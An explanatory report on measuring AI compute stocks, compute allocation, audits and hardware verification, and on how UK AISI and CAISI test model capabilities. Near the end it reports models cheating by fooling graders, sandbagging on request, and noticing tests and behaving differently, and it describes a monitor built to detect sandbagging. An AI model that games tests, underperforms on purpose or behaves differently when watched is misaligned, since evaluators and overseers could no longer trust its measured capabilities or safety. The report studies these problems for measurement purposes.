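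Real sites also vary in size, so their independent errors cancel less than in the example. The five largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's list have about 28% of the total power.

Missing sites are a bigger problem than any of these errors. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times the compute at the listed sites.

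Epoch AI estimated the list's coverage by comparing the listed data centres with its own figures for chip sales, so the list cannot be used as an independent check on total sales. The US Census Bureau can estimate how many people its census missed because it sends interviewers to sample areas without relying on the census records. An agency could do the same for data centres by searching randomly chosen areas without consulting the list. Random areas would contain few data centres, however, so the agency would have to concentrate on places with large power lines or cheap land.

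### What governments already collect

Several public bodies publish related figures, but none is a count of AI chips, and most are based on reports from the companies involved.

| Publisher | What it counts | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Monthly spending on building data centres | Reports by project owners, in a sample survey |
| US Energy Information Administration | Electricity sales to homes, commerce and industry | Reports by utilities |
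| European Commission | Energy use and other data for sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power | Compulsory reports by data-centre operators |
| China's industry ministry | National computing capacity, in operations per second | Government totals that outsiders cannot easily check |
| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Public cloud regions, meaning groups of data centres that a cloud company offers under one name | Cloud companies' public listings |

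The Census Bureau's construction series would show a building boom early, but it largely leaves out the servers. On Epoch AI's cost assumptions, construction and land make up only about a third of an AI data centre's cost. The series also wouldn't show whether a building holds this year's chips or chips from three years ago.

Utilities are third parties that meter electricity use, so their reports are closer to independent measurement than anything else in the table. But ordinary electricity sales statistics count most data centres in the commercial sector, along with offices and shops. The best-known estimate for data centres alone comes from a model built by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, notes that the laboratory's upper estimate for 2025 was about 50% higher than its lower one, and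 that the gap widens to nearly 80% by 2028. The laboratory's researchers blamed the gap partly on how little operators disclose.

Even an exact figure for electricity use would not show exactly how much compute a country has, because data centres do not run at full power all the time. Epoch AI estimates that they use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average. Two countries with the same electricity use could therefore have different amounts of compute, even if they had bought identical chips.

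The European scheme comes closest to a register of data centres, since it asks each operator for the site's installed IT power. Operators supply the figures themselves, and many did not report in the first year. The scheme also covers ordinary data centres that store files or run websites, so it would need to ask separately about AI chips before anyone could use its totals to estimate AI compute.

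China's totals measure computing rather than money or electricity. Comparing them with Epoch AI's requires knowing which number format each uses, because the same chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The OECD counts a cloud region with a few hundred AI chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

### Whose compute is it?

A satellite image shows where a data centre is but not who uses it. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of it, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 is used by Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX. Sriram reports that SpaceX now makes its AI money mainly by renting out data centres, including to Google, which also owns huge numbers of chips.

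An agency could count Colossus 1 under SpaceX in a table of owners or under Anthropic in a table of users. If it added the chips SpaceX owns to those Anthropic uses, it would count the site's 276,000 H100-equivalents twice. Epoch AI avoids this by publishing separate estimates for owners and users.

The owners of AI compute are easier to survey than its users. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. To work out how much compute each user has, an agency would also need the rental contracts, which are often secret. In October 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as both owner and user of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as the owner of chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but it marked both identifications as speculative.

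Chips rented abroad create a similar problem for national totals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could get around location-based checks by renting data centres in other countries. A national figure could follow GDP, which counts production inside a country regardless of who owns the company. It would then include foreign developers' chips in the country and leave out chips that domestic developers rent abroad. To track what domestic developers can do, an agency would need a second table counting the compute they use in any country.

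Outsiders can mistake an ordinary data centre for one that runs AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five buildings and a tent-like structure from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. The site's projected compute fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Even when outsiders are certain that a site holds AI chips, they cannot tell from the building or its power supply whether the chips are training one large model or answering millions of customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a single site can run many jobs at once for different users.

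## How could an outsider verify what the compute was used for?

An outsider needs information from inside the data centre to find out what a company uses its chips for. For now, that information comes almost entirely from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. All three had relied on compute figures that developers reported, and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

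### Two estimates of the same training run

Analysts can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

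The estimate from the hardware is:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that the training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, to work out both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

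6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported that training took 30.8 million chip-hours on up to 16,000 H100s, which is equivalent to running all 16,000 for about 80 days, or 6.9 million seconds. An H100's peak rate in the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used is about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second. Meta put utilisation at 38% to 43%. At 40%, this gives:

16,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 6.9×10⁶ ≈ 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP

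The second estimate is about 15% higher. The two estimates would match if utilisation had averaged about 35% over all the chip-hours. That is plausible, because Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and the chip-hours include time spent waiting for restarts. But Meta supplied every input except the chip's peak rate, so the rough agreement shows only that its figures are consistent with one another.

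For most frontier models, only the developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, the utilisation, and which chips were used for how long. Outsiders can still calculate an upper limit. If all 1.11 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 were used for one training run for 90 days, at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they would perform about 7×10²⁷ operations, about 14 times as many as in the largest run Epoch AI lists. The real figure for any one run could be far lower, since three companies use the site and some of its chips presumably serve customers.

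The formula with the factor of six also assumes a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Using the larger number in the formula would overestimate the training compute by a factor of about 24.

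### What counts as training?

Even an honest developer has to decide which work to include. It may have trained several versions of a model and kept only the best. It may have used an older model to write some of the training text (*synthetic data*), or trained the new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model that took a great deal of compute to build (*distillation*).

Reinforcement learning makes the count even harder. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model generates ten attempts of equal length for each one it learns from, training uses 10 × 2 + 6, or 26, operations per parameter for each token learned from, more than four times the 6 that the formula gives.

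*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven accounting principles for laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute.

| Principle | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Count everything the project used | Includes abandoned versions, synthetic data and the training of a teacher model |
| Leave out free, openly available resources | Excludes the compute behind a downloaded model, unless perhaps the same developer had recently released it |
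| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Excludes, for example, filtering child abuse images from the data, if this does not make the model more capable |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Covers compute that the developer cannot know exactly, such as when it queries another company's model |
| Require itemised reports | Makes the developer justify each estimate and exemption |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Catches a developer that lowers one by raising the other, for example by paying people to write data |
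| Update the rules regularly | Keeps the definition in line with new training methods |

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on its main training run, 30 on abandoned versions, 20 on synthetic data, 40 on a teacher model, 50 on reinforcement learning and 10 on work that only reduces risks. It could honestly report 100 units for the main run alone, 240 under these principles or 250 for everything, so a table that mixed these figures would make identical developers look very different.

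The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had earlier recommended a narrower count that covered only end-to-end training and left out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers leave out large parts of the work. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer, DeepSeek, reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They argue that the true cost was much higher because the model had learned from the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1, whose cost DeepSeek had not reported.

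The example is weaker than it looked at the time. DeepSeek later said that training R1 from its existing base model cost only about $294,000. But it had also said in its original paper that its total excluded earlier research and trial runs, which may well have cost far more. The $6 million was the cost of one training run, though many readers took it for the cost of creating the model.

A statistical office could adopt most of these principles, but it has less reason to leave out safety work. Casper and colleagues exempt that work so that a legal threshold does not discourage it. Counting safety work in a statistic would not penalize it, so the office could include it and report it on a separate line.

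They also accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that later contributes to several models. An office can avoid that problem by instead measuring how a company allocated all its compute over a fixed period, which doesn't require assigning each experiment to a particular model.

### A published and audited breakdown

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen set out the most detailed plan for measuring how companies allocate compute. They want companies to shift compute away from making AI more capable, and a promise to do so is of little use unless someone can check it.

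Their plan starts with a log of every computing job. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research, the entry also records the job's owner, code and datasets. For inference, it records the account, model and number of tokens, with a transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry identifies the agent.

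The company then converts chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Suppose research uses 600,000 chip-hours on H100s, and serving customers uses 400,000 chip-hours on newer chips that are each worth 2.5 H100s. Research accounts for 60% of the raw chip-hours, but only 37.5% after conversion. If each newer chip were worth only 2 H100s, research would account for about 43%. Dean and Larsen therefore want the company to publish its conversion rates.

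Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Any job that makes models more capable counts as *capabilities* work, even if it also improves safety. That includes experimenting on algorithms, producing training data, training models and running the internal inference that supports these activities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

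The company might then publish the results every two weeks. In their invented example, 66% of compute counts as capabilities work. Of all compute, 64% goes directly to research and 2% serves customers in exchanges that are later used in training. The company would also publish its method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities work. It would choose these projects at random, weighted by compute, so that readers could judge whether the labels were fair.

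Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later moving them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their plan could withstand strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. This figure comes from reasoning about how companies might misreport, not from a trial audit of a real developer. They also say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

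Whether an error of 6% matters depends on how the figure is used. The paper discusses a 15% cap on capabilities work. If the 6% refers to a share of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported. The error would hardly matter to a reader who only wanted to know whether research took closer to 20% or 60% of a company's compute.

### What an auditor can establish from the logs

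*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says the auditor has to check both that the compute it can see matches the claimed allocation and that the company has no other compute.

Company logs help a great deal with the first task. An auditor can add up the entries, compare the total with the published figure, and reclassify a random sample of jobs after reading their code. This would expose arithmetic errors and jobs labeled too favorably, which nobody can detect from a self-report alone. It would also make careless reporting riskier for executives, because someone else would see the records behind the number.

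The second task needs evidence from outside the logs. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its logs account for 93% of them, the other 23.5 million were either idle or missing from the logs. That is about three-quarters of the chip-hours Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. The auditor has to check whether the supposedly idle chips were really idle, perhaps from their power use.

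An outsider also has to know how many chips there are. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's stock is far too wide to reveal a missing 7%. Delivery records and site visits would narrow the interval.

Cloud companies can provide another check. Their billing systems already record which chips a customer used and for how many hours, and often how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari thinks governments could use such records today. They would be particularly useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware and don't control the cloud companies' records. They would help less with Google, which runs its own data centres. The records are also less independent when the cloud company has invested in the developer.

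Billing records can confirm the total number of hours, but they don't show how the developer used them. To learn that, the auditor still relies on the developer's logs and the software that writes them. BLS's check of its payroll survey against employers' insurance returns has the same weakness. Even a legally required audit would not remove the problem if the company wrote the records being audited.

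*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can rule out. The lower the level, the more auditors depend on what the company tells them. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they can rule out deception large enough to matter.

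These levels apply to audits of safety and security claims, but Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also be able to see how a company allocates its compute. An audit that tested a company's logs would probably belong at one of the lower levels. Finding that the company had no hidden compute would require an audit close to level 4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

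They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as models and software change. That supports Dean and Larsen's short reporting period, but an auditor would struggle to repeat a full investigation every two weeks. A deep audit once or twice a year, with automated checks in between, seems more realistic.

### Records that the company cannot rewrite

An inspector could rely less on company logs by recording what the computers do as they do it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes such a system in a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. He designed it for an agreement between rival states, so neither side has to trust the other's computer chips. It would work as follows:

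1. *Network taps*, simple devices on the data cables, copy the traffic of the company's AI servers.
2. The taps turn each record into a *hash*, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the record. The inspector receives the signed hashes, which do not reveal the contents, and the company keeps the full records.
3. Later, the inspector picks a random sample of hashes. The company has to enter the matching records into a secure facility with no outside connection.
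4. Computers in the facility rerun the sampled jobs and check that the declared model and inputs produce the recorded outputs.
5. Only the result leaves the facility, in a format that both sides have agreed beforehand.

The hashes are a *cryptographic commitment*. They hold the company to its original records before it knows which ones the inspector will ask for. If a share f of the records is false, and the inspector checks n of them at random:

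Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance is 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95%. These numbers barely change with the size of the data centre, so the inspector needs to rerun only a tiny fraction of the work.

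Cankaya argues that random checks deter cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a company would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 10% would be enough. The publisher of a voluntary statistic could not rely on this deterrent, because a company caught misreporting might lose little beyond some embarrassment.

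False alarms are a serious problem. A rerun of an honest job may fail to match because of a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, and if one honest job in 10,000 failed to match, a million checks would produce 100 false alarms. Inspectors could not treat them all as cheating without soon wrecking the agreement, or accept every excuse and still deter cheating. Cankaya therefore wants tests to establish the usual causes of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

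The system also needs guards and inspections to make sure the taps are on the right cables and nobody has tampered with them. Taps in declared data centres would reveal nothing about an undeclared one, so inspectors would still have to count chips and sites.

Cankaya doubts that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, are enough to police a treaty. They do not show which model ran or what it did. But a statistical office would want to publish such totals, and it could estimate them from far fewer checks than policing a treaty would require. If the office drew 1,000 chip-hours at random from the committed records and found that 640 had gone to research, it would estimate research's share at 64%, with a 90% interval of about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. That interval would cover only sampling error, not errors in classifying the work. Rerunning a job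 can confirm which model and code a company used, but someone still has to decide whether an experiment was mainly about safety or capability.

### How close these methods are to use

Cankaya wants a system that people could build from existing parts and install within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are design goals, and he invites experts to find the flaws.

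Ansari reviewed 20 proposed ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware, and rated their readiness from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Methods rated "near-term" need engineering work but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. He based the ratings on published work, not on his own tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

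| Way of monitoring compute | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Currently deployable | They leave out computers that a developer owns |
| Software that classifies jobs | Currently deployable if companies cooperate; near-term if they may cheat | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can spread its work across several providers |
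| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, also uses a lot of power |
| Counters built into the chips | Requires R&D | Chip makers would need years to develop and distribute them |

The best result for software that classifies jobs is 95% accuracy in recognising AI training. Even at that accuracy, many of the jobs it flags can be false alarms when training jobs are rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so about half its flags would be wrong. An auditor could use the software to choose which jobs to examine, but would need to correct for its errors before publishing a count of training runs.

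Counters inside the chips would measure FLOP most directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them. He also ranks cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model among the least mature methods.

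Methods for proving which model answered a question have advanced faster. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic and academic and industry partners had released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model generated a particular reply. A testing institute could use it to confirm that customers were using the model it had examined. When Anthropic's team tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds and did not require trusting the company's logs.

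Producing FlashProve's proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. No company could afford that for every reply. But if an inspector demanded proof of only one reply in 1,000, the extra computing would be about 7% to 9%. The team has not guaranteed that its paper, formal proofs and working code all match, so someone would need to check the prototype carefully before a government relied on it. FlashProve also covers only replies, so it cannot show how much compute went into training.

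*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes another experiment, which compared the electric current a chip draws with reference measurements of the job the company declared. The check needs a complete and accurate set of references, so an inspector would have to obtain them without depending on the company. The paper left open, among other questions, how stable the readings are over time and how often they raise an alarm. An agency would have to settle both before it could put an error margin on a published figure.

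## Can a state body measure capabilities itself?

Two state bodies already measure capabilities themselves. Anyone who can send tasks to a model can mark the answers, whereas an outsider needs a company's records to learn how it divides its compute. AISI, the UK's testing institute, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), has reported scores well below what some developers' own results implied. But both bodies need developers' consent to test the most advanced models properly.

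### AISI's trends report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the closest thing so far to an official series on AI capabilities. It covers more than 30 models, the newest from October 2025. Until then the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but no second one seems to have appeared in the year since.

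The tests cover cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, long tasks that a model carries out alone, the risk of losing control of a model, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society. The simplest tests are questions and hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. In longer tasks, a model might write instructions for a laboratory experiment or work through a simulated computer network. To test safeguards, AISI's experts try to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

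| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | About 40% lower, 2022 | About 60% higher, 2025 |
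| Success on simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Time an expert needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI also runs trials on people. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. Such a trial comes closer than a test score to measuring what a government wants to know, but recruiting people for every new model would be slow.

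UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every eight months. It calls this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. The figures in the table are too rounded to confirm the rate. Growth from 10 minutes to an hour over 30 months would be a doubling roughly every year, while growth from 5 minutes to 75 over the same period would be one every eight months. In a later post, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up.

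For most tests, AISI gives each model ten attempts at every task and works out its success rate on each one. It then calculates:

Standard error = standard deviation of the tasks' success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

If the success rates on 50 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is about 5.7 percentage points. An interval of one standard error either side of the measured average covers the true average about two-thirds of the time, and a 95% interval is almost twice as wide. This calculation covers the uncertainty from choosing these tasks rather than similar ones, but not the possibility that the tasks test the wrong skill.

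Many of AISI's charts show the best score so far, so the line can never fall. When many models take a noisy test, the top score is usually partly luck, so a line of record scores tends to be a little too high. AISI also dates each model by its first release, even where it tested a later version, which can make early models look better than they were and progress look slower.

The trends report doesn't name the models or their developers, because AISI wanted to show broad trends without ranking companies. Readers therefore can't compare its scores with a developer's own. AISI does name models in shorter posts about single releases, such as its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

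### CAISI's scores and the developers' own

CAISI names the models it tests. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gap in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The announcement of the results quoted the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates".

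Three months later, CAISI reported a more mixed result for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. It scored 40.0% on a set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

The clearest disagreement with a developer concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

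| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |
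| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so the gap came mainly from the choice of tests and isn't evidence that DeepSeek invented its scores. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results.

V4 may have been worse at long practical tasks than at exam questions. Its weak score on PortBench might suggest that DeepSeek had trained it to do well on public tests, but leaked questions probably can't explain the whole gap, because V4 also did badly on the hacking tasks, which are public.

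To combine the benchmarks into one number, CAISI adapted *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

Chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

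Both scores have a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points, which doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. If it had used only the mathematics benchmarks, V4 would have ranked above Opus 4.6.

CAISI found a similar disagreement over GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points. The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error of 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. CAISI dated the assessment 8 July, although in June the administration had stopped it from publishing such reports, according to Transformer's *Making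 CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What ten attempts can show

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10.

With so few attempts, a *Wilson interval* gives a reasonable range for the true success rate. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is:

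(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so both versions could have a true success rate of 45%. The Wilson formula also gives sensible answers at the extremes. If a model failed all ten attempts, the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 28%, while the usual textbook formula would give an interval of zero width.

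Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two versions directly. If they were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these runs alone do not establish it.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 84 attempts could use 8.4 billion tokens. The comparison would still cover only this one network, and AISI would need to test more networks to learn whether a version was better at attacking networks in general.

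Counting the steps completed gives more information from each attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But TechInformed points out that later steps are harder, because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The ratio of the two averages, about 60%, therefore doesn't measure how capable Kimi K3 was relative to the leaders.

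The simulation is also easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers built in. A model that completed it every time might still fail against a well-defended company.

### How the procedure changes the score

A *test harness* is the software, tools and settings a tester uses to run a model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules a model has to discover by playing. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

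Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and the higher one for judging what Astra can do with its developer's software. If an agency switched from one harness to the other between editions, it could report a rise of 37 points even though the model hadn't changed.

AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave to one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best setup, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate as it did with an unimproved one. The wording of a prompt can also matter. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

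An agency could publish one figure from a fixed harness to show the trend and another from its best effort to show how capable the model might be. The second costs more and is never final, because someone may later find a better setup.

Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. The nonprofit METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it fools the marking program instead of doing the task.

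An example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves 45 without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 56% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 65% if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls by 5 points each time tasks double in length, the 50% time horizon is 4, 19 or 64 hours, respectively.

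Counting every cheat as a failure may understate what a model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR had warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, so the two higher values for GPT-5.6 Sol deserve little weight. A state body publishing an official series would need to set its rule on cheating before anyone saw the results.

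### What still depends on the developer

How much an agency can do alone depends on whether it can download the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, but a *closed* model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.

| What the agency needs | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Private test tasks | It can keep them on its own computers | It has to send them to someone else's |
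| Its own harness and computing budget | Yes | Mostly, though the developer can limit settings and use |
| The model before release | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| A version without safeguards | It can often remove them itself | Only if the developer agrees |
| Signs that the model noticed the test | It can study the model's reasoning and internal activity | Only as far as the developer shares them |

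Governments can write private test tasks without anyone's permission, but the tasks become less private with use. CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which had to process every task. Unless a contract prevents the companies from keeping the tasks, an agency should replace some of them regularly.

An agency that pays for its own computing doesn't have to depend on developers for it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies have supplied the access and tokens for them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. AISI can afford more testing than CAISI, since its funding is almost six times CAISI's by Transformer's estimate and about eight times by the Associated Press's.

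Access to unreleased models is the hardest thing for a state body to replace. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. But the agreements behind such tests are voluntary, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A statistical series that relied on early access would have had a missing or late figure for one of the year's most important models.

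Safeguards can make a capable model look weak, because a refusal to attempt a hacking task is scored as a failure. For its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of the American models without *system-level* safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests. These versions still had *model-level* safeguards, the refusals they learned in training, so some of their scores may be too low. CAISI needed the developers' help to test these versions.

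AISI admits it may underestimate what models can do. It often can't retrain a closed model for a task, and it doesn't always build special tools for each model or give the model as much computing power as it could use.

The agencies can therefore test open-weight models most independently, but these are usually not the most capable. In 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind closed models. An official series that covered only open-weight models would depend much less on developers, but it would come too late to warn anyone about the newest capabilities.

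### Do models notice the test?

AI models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. AISI has confirmed that they can also *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse, when told to. Sandbagging would make a capability score too low, while a model that behaved better because it noticed a safety test would get too high a safety score.

AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, though, models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

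If the monitor never missed a case and the records were a random sample, finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%. The monitor also can't catch a model that underperforms without writing down its intention.

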